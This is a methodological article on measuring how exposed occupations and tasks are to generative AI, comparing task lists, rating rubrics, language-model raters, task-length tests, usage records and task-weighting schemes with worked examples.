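The ILO's 2025 index of exposure to generative AI began with a long task list and ended with a short one. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), the ILO working paper behind the index, used Poland's official classification of occupations, which contains 29,753 tasks, about ten times as many as ISCO-08. Most of the extra length comes from dividing occupations, rather than tasks, more finely. The Polish system breaks 423 ISCO-08 occupations into 2,541 and lists about 12 tasks for each, compared with roughly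 7 per occupation in ISCO-08.

Gmyrek and colleagues wanted workers to rate the tasks, but asking about all of them would have been "too cumbersome for a survey", so they drew a sample of 2,861 tasks that represented each of nine broad occupational groups. Every task needed at least 20 ratings, and early tests suggested that people could rate 35 tasks before tiring. They recruited 1,640 employed people in Poland, who rated tasks from their own broad group on a scale from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). They removed 105 people who had mostly answered "don't know", then dropped the remaining "don't know" answers, which left 52,558 ratings.

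Some of the tasks were too specialised for the people rating them. One of the tasks with the most "don't know" answers was operating the centrifuges and filters that separate fermented milk mass into yeast slurry. About 10% of answers in manual and technical groups were "don't know", twice the share in the other groups. Detailed tasks are easier to picture for people who do them, but fewer people do them.

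A smaller group of experts then reviewed the workers' scores and adjusted some of them. Gmyrek and colleagues used the adjusted scores to build an AI system that predicted scores, first for the rest of the Polish tasks and then for the short ISCO-08 list. From the ISCO-08 scores, they estimate that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and that 3.3% are in the most exposed category. Gmyrek's interactive chart, *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, shows the category of each ISCO-08 occupation and the exposure of its tasks.

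The long list thus affects the global figures only indirectly, through the examples that taught the system how to score. It is also impossible to say how much of the change from the ILO's 2023 index came from the list, because the raters, the AI models and the technology changed too.

Other researchers, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), applied the index's occupation scores to employment data from 141 countries in *The Jagged Global Economy* and got national exposure scores from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. They acknowledge that this ignores how tasks within an occupation differ between countries. A clerk in Burundi gets the same score as a clerk in Luxembourg, so a longer task list for one country, such as Poland, does little to improve the estimates for others.

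### Splitting activities into steps

In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) used much smaller units. They had language models split each of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities into the steps a worker would take.

Four models each wrote a sequence of 5 to 12 steps for every activity. Each model then read all four drafts, wrote a combined version, and voted for the best of the four combined versions. Gao and Huang kept the winner when at least three of the four models agreed, which settled 1,564 activities. Three stronger models voted on another 502 and reached a majority on 397. The researchers dropped the remaining 126, leaving 1,961 activities and 15,817 steps, about eight steps per activity.

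They then grouped the steps by similarity of wording, without using exposure scores, and found seven classes. They assigned each activity to the class that contained the largest share of its steps, or to a mixed group if no class had at least 40%. Steps too generic to fit any class formed another group. They then compared the average exposure of the activities in each group.

Activities made up mostly of physical work with tools had an average exposure of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those made up mostly of planning and design averaged 0.499. These two groups were far from the other six, which were within 0.107 of each other. To check whether chance could explain the differences, Gao and Huang shuffled the activities into random groups of the same sizes 20,000 times. The gap between the highest and lowest random groups averaged 0.074 and never reached the observed 0.445.

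The average for diagnostic analysis, one of the seven classes, hides large differences in exposure. Dividing the steps into twelve classes instead of seven split this class into three parts, with average exposures from 0.031 for monitoring physical equipment to 0.604 for analysing data. That range is wider than the gap between the two extreme groups. The steps had been grouped together because their descriptions used similar words, such as "inspect", "examine" and "review". Similar wording is a poor guide to whether AI can do the work, since a technician has to be present to inspect a boiler, unlike an analyst inspecting a spreadsheet.

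Gao and Huang scored the exposure of whole activities and used the steps only to sort the activities. If AI could do six of an activity's eight steps, all eight share one score. The study therefore cannot show whether rating steps separately would raise or lower measured exposure.

The scores also come from language models. The main ones are from Gao and Huang's earlier paper, *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026), in which four models judged what AI could do in each activity. Gao and Huang combined these judgements with a score for business risk, so that a high risk blocks automation however capable the AI is. They adjusted the scores using 31 experts' judgements of a sample of 100 activities. As a check, they repeated the comparison with GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and got almost the same averages for the two extremes, 0.086 and 0.497, though these ratings also come from a language model.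 Two older measures did not use language models, but they cover whole occupations, so they are of little use for judging individual activities.

The earlier paper also shows that the effect of splitting a task can depend on how researchers combine the scores of its parts. It gives a whole task the lowest score among its activities, so listing another activity can only lower the task's score or leave it unchanged. For example, a task with four writing activities that score 1 and one physical activity that scores 0 gets a score of 0, although the average is 0.8.

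Another limit is that the steps have no time weights. Gao and Huang report that 35.6% of all steps are generic ones such as reviewing, documenting and following up, and they suggest that AI might shrink this layer of work in nearly every occupation. That figure is a share of steps, not of hours. In their example of a plumber repairing a burst pipe, filing the record and cutting out the damaged section each count as one step, although the two are unlikely to take the same time.

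### Where to stop

Researchers still rate whole occupations because it takes little work and because government statistics count workers by occupation, so they can calculate a headline figure without first combining ratings of separate tasks. But a rater has to give one answer for all the different things an accountant does.

Task statements are the finest level at which O*NET collects ratings of importance and frequency from workers and experts. Anyone who splits tasks further has to invent both the parts and the time each one takes. In Dominski and colleagues' data, for example, a language model estimated that gathering a tax client's documents takes 20% of the task's time. Any error in that estimate directly affects the task's score.

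Even so, task statements are often too broad to rate. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, point out that many statements combine several activities, so it is often unclear which part matters in a given situation. They split O*NET's tasks into 15,989 smaller activities and sorted 13,275 AI applications into them. In one group of 222 activities that all involve creating information, 99 had at least one AI application and 123 had none, so a single rating for the whole group would be wrong for many of its members. Mouchel and colleagues instead tell a language model to split each task into two to five subtasks before choosing one label for the whole task.

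Very small pieces have the opposite problem, because they leave out context that a rater needs. In Cai and colleagues' system, the O*NET task "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" falls under the activity "Select method". A rater who sees only "Select method" cannot tell whether the work involves chromosomes or bank loans.

Small steps can also misdescribe the work. Three people rated how well Gao and Huang's models had split 79 activities into steps, and the average scores were high, including 4.63 out of 5 for faithfulness. But the raters noticed some filler steps and found that the models sometimes turned planning or directing an activity into carrying it out. A manager who plans a repair would then get the repairer's list of steps. Gao and Huang add that some work, such as staying alert for hours or handling a customer's emotions, does not break into steps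 easily, so lists of steps probably leave out too much of it.

Cost used to be a strong reason to keep task lists short, and for human raters it still is. To get 20 ratings for each of the 29,753 Polish tasks, with 35 ratings per person, the ILO survey would have needed about 17,000 people. Language models are far cheaper. Dominski and colleagues paid about $520, including the cost of splitting the tasks, for three models to rate 99,157 subtasks on three questions at four stages of AI capability. Checking the ratings is now the expensive part. In the Civil Service study, fifteen experts scored 71 of the 2.7 million tasks, enough to compare people with models in general but not to find the kinds of work that the models misjudge.

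These trade-offs suggest splitting a task only until one answer fits each piece. The clerk's records work needs splitting because AI could do only some of it. Splitting data entry would add ratings without changing the result, since AI could do all of it. But someone has to decide which tasks to split, and the splits above gave the clerk figures from 30% to 65%, so a person who already knows the ratings could choose a split that produces the figure they want. Dominski and colleagues reduced this risk by splitting every task under instructions to ignore what AI could do, before any model rated it.

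## Scoring tasks by judgement, test and usage records

Researchers can score tasks by asking people or language models to judge what AI could do, by giving AI systems the tasks and checking the results, or by counting how often people already use AI for them. Task size affects all three methods. Judged scores are subject to the rounding effect, AI systems tend to fail more often on longer tasks, and usage counts per task shrink when researchers divide the same usage among more tasks.

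### The rubric behind most judgements

Most scores based on judgement follow a rating rubric that Eloundou and colleagues published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Raters judge whether AI could halve the time a task takes and choose one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI could not halve the time, or would lower the quality | 0 |
| E1 | A general-purpose AI system could halve the time by itself | 1 |
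| E2 | It could do so only with additional software | ½ |
| E3 | It could do so only if it could also work with images | ½ |

Eloundou and colleagues collected labels from people and from GPT-4. The people, who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models, labelled O*NET's detailed work activities and a sample of its tasks. The researchers worked out the other task scores from the activities that each task involves. GPT-4 labelled the tasks directly and was also given the occupation. One human label for an activity therefore affected every task that involves it, while GPT-4 could give each of those tasks a different label.

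GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on whether a task was directly exposed (E1) in 80.8% of cases. GPT-4 gave that label to only 13.5% of tasks. If the annotators used it about as often, random labelling would have produced about 77% agreement, only slightly less than the actual rate. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of unit size, because the raters and the units changed together.

The wording of the instructions also affected the results. Using their main GPT-4 prompt, Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure rose with an older score based on AI patents, but a second prompt produced no statistically significant relationship.

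These labels are the basis of the paper's best-known estimate, that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19% have at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the labels describe what a language model could do in early 2023, yet researchers still use them to study employment in 2026.

### Raters who split the task first

Mouchel and colleagues had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate O*NET's tasks with an updated rubric. The ratings assumed a 2026 AI system that can plan, browse the public web and use ordinary office programs. In one version, the models first split each task into subtasks, then labelled the whole task according to the subtask that takes the most time, which Mouchel and colleagues call the bottleneck. This rule keeps a task from counting as exposed just because AI can speed up a small part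 of it.

The label can still depend on how the rater divides the task. The invented clerk spends 10 hours on drafting, and AI could take over 6 of them. A rater might split the 10 hours into 4 hours of difficult letters, 3 hours of routine replies and 3 hours of reminders. The difficult letters are the longest part, so a rater who follows the rule literally will call drafting not exposed, although AI could save more than half the time. If the rater lists the replies and reminders as a single 6-hour part, drafting becomes exposed.

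The models that split tasks gave much lower scores. The table shows the share of US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. Based on GPT-4's labels from 2023, the share was 27.7%, or 36.2 million workers.

| How the seven models' scores were combined | Rated without splitting or other context | Rated with splitting and other context |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 52.8% (69.0 million) | 29.9% (39.0 million) |
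| Calibrated to Claude usage | 38.2% (49.9 million) | 23.0% (30.1 million) |

Mouchel and colleagues calibrated the scores by weighting the seven models so that the combined score came as close as possible to Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. About 92% of tasks in those records count as unused, so models that gave low scores received more weight. Qwen3, which had the lowest average score, received about half of the total weight.

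Splitting may explain some of the fall from 52.8% to 29.9%, but the experiment cannot show how much. The models that had to split tasks were also the only ones given up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, along with six O*NET ratings of working conditions, such as how often people in the occupation talk face to face and how important it is to be exact. A news passage about a failed product or a reminder that the job involves responsibility for other people's safety could lower a score. Mouchel and colleagues note that they would have to add these things one at a time to separate their effects.

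Dominski and colleagues also had language models split tasks, and the exposure scores went up. The two results are compatible because the studies combined the parts differently. Dominski and colleagues scored every part and added up the scores, weighted by time, so a small part that AI could do always raised the total. In the MIT index, such a part does not affect the score unless it dominates the task. An exposure study that splits tasks therefore needs to report how it combined the parts.

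The extra context did not help the models rank tasks correctly. Mouchel and colleagues measured the ranking with the AUC, which here is the probability that a task people bring to Claude scores higher than one they do not. With equal weights, the AUC was 0.813 without the context and 0.797 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Credit for software that nobody has built

The new raters and GPT-4 disagreed mostly about the labels E2 and E3, which are for tasks that would need additional software, deeper access to an employer's systems or the ability to work with images. GPT-4 gave these labels to 41.4% of tasks, and the seven models with added context gave them to between 12% and 24%. Six of the seven labelled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did.

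The average task score depends heavily on the credit given to E2 and E3, which is usually half. With GPT-4's labels, the average is about 0.135 + *c* × 0.414, where *c* is the credit. That is 0.14 with no credit, 0.34 with half credit and 0.55 with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues calculated how the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 changes with the credit.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | GPT-4's 2023 labels | New index, equal weights | New index, calibrated |
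|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the same tasks and the same judgements about AI, the 2023 labels count between 5.5 million and 74.1 million workers as exposed, or about 4% to 57% of the workforce covered, depending on how much credit software that nobody has built gets. The calibrated index gives a higher total than the 2023 labels when only direct exposure counts, and a lower one when unbuilt software gets half credit or more.

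The credit given to E2 also affects how much splitting a task changes its score. Suppose a clerk handling customers' complaints spends 40% of the time writing replies, which a chatbot could do alone, and 60% looking up orders, which it could do only with access to the company's database. Rated as a whole, the task is E2, because the chatbot alone would save less than half the time. With half credit for E2, the whole task scores 0.5, but rating the two parts separately gives 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.7. With no credit, splitting raises the score from 0 to 0.4, and with full credit the score is 1 either way. Two teams could therefore split the same tasks in the same way and disagree about whether splitting changes the score, because they credit E2 differently.

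### How much the raters disagree

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and identical tasks to three newer models and found that the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gives more detail from the same work. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, average exposure ran from 0.14 to 0.51, and agreement on labels between the models ranged from 57% to 73%.

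Popular accounts describe the range of 14% to 51% differently. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, while IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The paper's 3.6-fold gap is in average exposure, which is closer to the university's description.

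When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment, the results depended on the rater. The size of the estimate for individual workers varied 2.4-fold, and the estimate for counties went from a statistically significant loss of employment to a statistically insignificant gain.

A gap of 37 points on a 100-point scale is larger than the effects of splitting measured so far. In Dominski and colleagues' test, rating tasks in parts raised scores by 2.0 to 14.5 points, while all the context in the MIT index lowered scores by about 15. If one study rates short tasks with one model and another rates long tasks with a different model, the whole difference in their results could come from the models. The problem is much smaller when the same model rates the same work both ways, because its general tendency to score high or low largely cancels out. Even then, one model is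 not enough, because the effect Dominski and colleagues found was seven times as large for Claude as for GPT.

Much of the disagreement seems to be over the boundary between tasks that are directly exposed and tasks that need additional software, which also determines the credit for unbuilt software. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) estimates that Claude 4.5 correctly labels 99% of directly exposed tasks, but also labels most tasks that need additional software as directly exposed. If a rater labelled as directly exposed every task that GPT-4 rated E2 or E3, the average score would rise from 0.34 to 0.55. That alone could produce an average as high as the 0.51 that Yin and colleagues report.

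Raters can agree much more closely than this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric, based on whether an AI system could learn a task through reinforcement learning, in which it practises and is rewarded for success. Across occupations, scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash had a correlation of 0.971 with those from GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.965 with those from GLM-5.3. The three models' average scores were between 29.0 and 33.1 out of 100. It is hard to tell whether the narrower question or the newer models explain the closer agreement.

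Raters generally agree more easily on how to rank jobs by exposure than on how exposed the jobs are. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the share of British jobs with an exposure score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the rater, although average exposure ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46. The paper therefore replaces the scores with percentile ranks. Ranks can be used to test whether more exposed jobs are growing more slowly, but they can't show how many jobs are exposed.

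The level of estimated exposure also depends on how recent the rating model is. The older models in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* scored tasks about 0.1 lower on average than their successors. The models disagreed most about administrative and clerical duties, usually because they read the rubric in different but defensible ways. General office clerks are therefore probably among the occupations whose estimated exposure depends most on the choice of rater.

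People's scores vary too much to provide a steady standard for judging the models. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), four people scored a random sample of tasks that a language model had already scored. Any two of them differed by 23.8 points on average, and the model differed from the average of all four by 12.3 points. A gap of ten points between two individual raters is therefore ordinary. The model's smaller gap does not show that it was more accurate than a typical human coder, because the average of four people's scores is steadier than one person's score.

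### Testing AI on tasks of different lengths

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving AI systems the tasks and having people check the results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this on an unusually large scale in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The first version, in March, covered just over 3,000 O*NET tasks and 17,000 evaluations, and the July version covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations.

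The researchers first used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time. For each remaining task they prepared up to two realistic examples, with all the information needed to do the work, and five of 41 models answered each example in no more than 700 words. People with experience of the job then estimated how long the task takes a person and scored the answers from 1 to 9 from a manager's point of view. The models scored 7 or more, meaning that a manager could use the answer without editing it, 60% of the time. They matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and did better than one 27% of the time.

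Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted this curve:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes the task takes a person)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0 means a 50% chance of success. Each tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate to about 53%.

When Mertens and colleagues analysed 2025 data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, they found that each tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08, four times as much as in their own data. METR's tasks are mostly in software. It summarises its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty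 and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

To compare the two slopes, the next table supposes that both curves give the same success rate for tasks of 100 minutes.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with the flatter slope (0.27) | Success with the steeper slope (1.08) |
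|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 74% | 93% |
| 10 minutes | 68% | 83% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 55% | 35% |
| 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) | 49% | 16% |

Success falls with task length partly because mistakes accumulate. Suppose that an AI system gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, and that one wrong step spoils the result. It will finish five steps correctly 77% of the time, ten steps 60% of the time and forty steps 13% of the time. Researchers who test this system one step at a time will report 95%, which applies when a person checks each step before the next one starts. Those who test it on the whole forty-step job will report 13%, which applies when nobody checks the work until the end.

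The length of the tasks on a list therefore affects the exposure score. Suppose AI succeeds on 60% of ten-hour tasks, and researchers split each one into ten one-hour tasks. If the shorter tasks follow the same curve, measured success rises to 66% with the flatter slope and 82% with the steeper one. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect of splitting, because neither study tested the same task whole and in parts. A one-hour task in the data is usually a different kind of work from one tenth of a ten-hour task.

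The slope also determines how much the length of tasks that AI can do changes with the success rate researchers require. Raising that rate from 60% to 80% shortens the tasks about eightfold with the steeper slope and more than four thousandfold with the flatter one. This is why Mertens and colleagues found that leading models reached 60% on tasks of about an hour and a half in mid-2024, but never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes, even in late 2025. If METR's newest tasks have the same slope as its 2025 data, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would be about an hour and a half at 80%.

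For the same reason, a doubling time can mislead when the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task the models they tested could do doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 3.6, while the success rate on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate, because a small rise in a nearly flat curve greatly increases the feasible task length.

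Mertens and colleagues looked for mistakes that might have made their curve too flat. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data lowered the slope of METR's curve only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in people's estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap between the two slopes. They think the difference in the kind of work is a more likely explanation, since METR's tasks mostly have one right answer and theirs often have many acceptable ones.

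Their examples may also leave out much of what makes long tasks hard. A report can take a person three days because they have to find the figures, ask colleagues and open a dozen files, but in this test the figures were already in the prompt. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include work that depends on files, software or repeated conversations. The 700-word limit could have had the opposite effect by making long tasks harder to answer well, although 84% of answers were under 600 words.

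The slope varies by type of work. The log-odds of success fell by 0.29 for each tenfold increase in task length in computing and mathematical occupations, and by 0.39 in personal care and service. In about half of the 22 job families, including legal work, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Dividing tasks more finely would therefore probably raise the measured success of AI for programmers more than for lawyers.

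### Counting what people ask AI to do

Usage records show what people already do with AI, so nobody has to guess what it could do. Anthropic's measure, by Massenkoff and McCrory, counts requests from companies' software as well as conversations with Claude. It gives each O*NET task a score called penetration, which Mouchel and colleagues write out as a formula:

penetration = [at least 100 work uses] × [2023 exposure score of at least 0.5] × *α*

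Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor *α* ranges from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand work over to Claude than when they work with it. The minimum of 100 observations protects users' privacy and excludes tasks with too little data. It is about 0.0025% of all traffic, which implies about 4 million observations in total.

A longer list leaves more tasks below the minimum. Suppose Claude gets 300 requests for help with the clerk's drafting, drafting counts as exposed under the 2023 ratings, and *α* is 0.8. Drafting takes 25% of the clerk's time, so it adds 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percentage points, to the clerk's score. The table shows the effect of dividing the same requests among more tasks.

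| How drafting is listed | Requests for each task | Points added to the clerk's score |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 300 | 20 |
| Routine letters (6 hours) and difficult letters (4 hours) | 210 and 90 | 12 |
| Four kinds of letter | 95, 80, 70 and 55 | 0 |

The clerk's use of AI is the same in every row. As long as *α* and the 2023 ratings stay the same, splitting a task can only lower its score or leave it unchanged, because a task with fewer than 100 uses cannot have a part with more than 100. Judged scores, however, can rise or fall when a task is split.

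The effect could be large on a real list. If 4 million observations were spread evenly over O*NET's 18,796 tasks, each would have about 213, well above the minimum. Spread over the 99,157 subtasks that Dominski and colleagues used, each would have about 40, which is below it. Real use is far from even, and only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match currently score above zero. A researcher using a finer list would have to collect more data or lower the minimum. Collecting more data would also raise scores on the existing list, because a task with 60 uses would pass the minimum if traffic doubled, even if its share of all use stayed the same.

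Sorting conversations into tasks adds another error. The sorting program matches each conversation to the O*NET task description closest to its text, so a conversation can easily end up under a general description that fits many jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which tasks they use AI for, and concluded that sorting chat records puts too many conversations into such general activities. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, give an example from this research. More than 15% of chats with OpenAI's models went to "edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations with only 1.6% of workers. In the chat records, the most-used 5% of tasks account for 57% of use, compared with 19% in the survey. A finer list of tasks would contain more similar descriptions, which would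 probably make these mistakes more common.

Anthropic's measure includes a condition based on the 2023 exposure scores, so it also cannot serve as an independent check on them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the same point about using a score built partly from theoretical exposure as evidence of adoption. Among the tasks that meet the condition, Mouchel and colleagues found that the 2023 scores were barely better than chance at identifying which ones people bring to Claude, with an AUC of 0.543. Their own raters reached 0.642 to 0.670 on the same tasks.

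### Whose use the records show

Some occupations use AI systems much more than their share of the workforce would suggest, and others much less. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment, but Yin and Ogut report that they generate 32% of the conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52% of those on its service for businesses. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment and generate 0.7% of conversations. An occupation's score therefore depends on how much its workers use the platform, as well as on what AI can do for them.

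Yin and Ogut estimated AI's effect on US employment after 2022 ten times, changing only the measure of AI use. The measures came from different releases of Anthropic's data, from Microsoft Copilot, and from combinations of usage records with the 2023 ratings. All ten estimates were negative, and the largest was 1.9 times the smallest. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed had employment lower by 0.12 percentage points using Anthropic's earliest consumer data, and by 0.22 points using the latest.

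Yin and Ogut compared Claude's consumer and business services directly, using the combined measure in three successive releases. The consumer data showed a statistically significant loss of jobs in each release, while the business data showed a gain. The gains were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so they are not evidence that AI creates jobs, but a researcher with only the business data would not have found the loss. Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the users, since Anthropic had sorted both sets of conversations with the same program and rubric. Companies may also send Claude different work than individuals in the same occupations do, which the comparison cannot rule out.

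Yin and Ogut propose dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform, which is its share of conversations divided by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group account for 32% of conversations and 3.4% of employment, a ratio of about 9. The correction moves statistical assistants down 340 places in the ranking and office clerks up 132. It also shrinks the estimated effect on employment by 42% with the Copilot data and by 93% with Anthropic's combined measure, leaving the second estimate indistinguishable from zero.

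This correction adjusts only for differences between occupations. If the clerks who use Claude use it mostly for letters, while most clerks spend their week on files and visitors, the records will still overstate the share of the job that letters make up. Correcting for that would require a representative survey of the time workers spend on each O*NET task, and Yin and Ogut know of none that links its answers to the tasks in the platform data.

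## Weighting tasks and choosing the cut-off

After scoring the tasks, researchers must decide how much each one counts towards its occupation's score and how high that score must be for the occupation to count as exposed. Of the common weights, only those based on working time keep a task's total weight the same however researchers split it. The choice of cut-off can change a headline figure even more than the choice of weights.

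### Five ways to weight the same week

Nearly all task-based studies use the weighted sum introduced earlier, in which researchers multiply each task's score by its weight and add up the results. The weights come from a second formula:

*w*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ ÷ (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of task *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the researchers' measure of its size. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The sum treats each task as a separate contribution, which is wrong if one unfinished task holds up the rest.

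The common schemes differ only in *r*. The next table keeps the hours and yes/no ratings from the clerk's 40-hour week and adds some invented details.

| Task | Exposed | Importance (1 to 5) | O*NET type | Times a week | Minutes each time | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling records | No | 4.5 | Core | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Drafting letters | Yes | 4.0 | Core | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Entering data | Yes | 2.9 | Supplemental | 5 | 72 | 6 |
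| Meeting visitors | No | 3.8 | Core | 20 | 12 | 4 |

The clerk's exposure ranges from 20% to 50%, depending on the weights.

| Weights | Exposed share of the total | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 of 4 tasks | 50% |
| Importance rating | 6.9 of 15.2 points | 45% |
| Core tasks 2, supplemental tasks 1 | 3 of 7 points | 43% |
| Frequency | 15 of 75 occurrences | 20% |
| Time | 16 of 40 hours | 40% |

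Weighting tasks equally requires no data beyond the task list, but work is not spread evenly across tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate that the three largest tasks in an occupation make up about 31% of its work on average. The median occupation in their data has 19 tasks, so three tasks would make up only 16% of the work if all tasks were equal in size.

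O*NET's importance ratings come from asking workers how important each task is to their occupation, without defining importance. Important tasks can be quick. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of barbers, who rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important but probably spend far longer cutting hair. The ratings also differ less than the tasks do, so *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses weights that grow exponentially with the rating. If the weight were *e* raised to the power of the rating, for example, a task rated 4.5 would count about 4.5 times as much as one rated 3.0, instead of 1.5 times as much.

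Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that workers spend 0.38 hours a day on the average core task and 0.25 on the average supplemental one, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The division into core and supplemental tasks has only two values, and it explains only 1.3% of the variation in their time estimates.

Weighting by frequency comes closer to weighting by time, but it ignores how long each task takes. Bouquet and Sheffi converted O*NET's frequency answers into occurrences per year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 2,080 for those that workers do hourly or more often. They divided each task's total by its occupation's total to get the task's share. Mouchel and colleagues use these shares to weight tasks in their exposure index.

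These shares equal time shares only if every occurrence takes equally long. Bouquet and Sheffi argue that this assumption matters little, because durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, while frequencies differ by up to 2,080 to one. When they counted each occurrence of a non-routine task twice, the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones, but only 56% when they counted each occurrence five times.

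Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that the frequency ranking of an occupation's tasks correlated significantly with their time estimates in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those was negative (−0.32). Bouquet and Sheffi gave all non-routine tasks the same multiplier, so their test could not show what happens when a particular rare task takes days. Neither team measured hours directly, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

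### The counting effect

Suppose someone splits "drafting letters" on the clerk's list into drafting replies, drafting reminders and drafting notices. AI could speed up each of them enough, so all three are rated exposed, as drafting letters was. Exposure by count rises from 2 of 4 tasks (50%) to 4 of 6 (67%). The clerk still spends 10 hours on drafting and 6 on data entry, so exposure by time stays at 40%.

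The rise from 50% to 67% is the counting effect. In general, if a list of *n* tasks has an average score of *E*, and someone replaces a task that scores *s* with *k* entries that also score *s*, the average changes by

(*k* − 1) × (*s* − *E*) ÷ (*n* + *k* − 1)

Splitting drafting into three entries raised exposure by 2 × 0.5 ÷ 6, or 17 percentage points. Splitting a task moves the average toward that task's score. If the editor had split handling records into three entries instead, exposure would have fallen to 2 of 6, or 33%. A single split has less effect on a longer list. With 20 tasks, 10 of them exposed, splitting an exposed task into three raises the average by 4.5 points.

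The effect of a split on any weighted sum follows from the same arithmetic. Before the split, the task adds *w* × *s* to the occupation's exposure. Afterwards, its parts add *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ and so on. The two are always equal if the following conditions hold:

- The weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole task.
- The score of the whole task is the average of the parts' scores, weighted in the same way.

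Equal weights violate the first condition and so produce the counting effect. Yes/no ratings of partly automatable tasks violate the second and so produce the rounding effect.

Hours meet the first condition, because the time spent on replies, reminders and notices adds up to the time spent on drafting. Importance ratings do not meet it, because if workers rate each of the three new entries 4.0, drafting contributes 12 points to the total instead of 4. The weights for core tasks have the same problem, since drafting contributes 6 points instead of 2.

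Frequency weights meet the condition for some splits and not for others. If the editor divides ten letters by kind into four replies, three reminders and three notices, there are still ten occurrences. But if the editor divides the work by step into planning, writing and checking, each letter counts three times, so drafting has 30 occurrences instead of 10 and the clerk's exposure by frequency rises from 20% to 37%. A frequency-weighted index is therefore safe when a longer list separates different kinds of work, but not when it separates the steps of one job.

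O*NET's editors did not design its task entries to be equal in size, so a measure that counts entries gives extra weight to the kind of work the list divides most finely. In many manual and personal-service jobs, this seems to be paperwork. Massage therapists, for example, have separate entries for developing treatment plans, keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists.

### Estimating the hours

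O*NET does not record how many hours workers spend on each task, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the hours by multiplying how often workers do each task by how long it takes each time.

The frequencies came from O*NET's survey of workers. "Hourly or more" was counted as seven times a day, "several times daily" as two, and the rarer categories as fractions based on each occupation's usual working hours and weeks.

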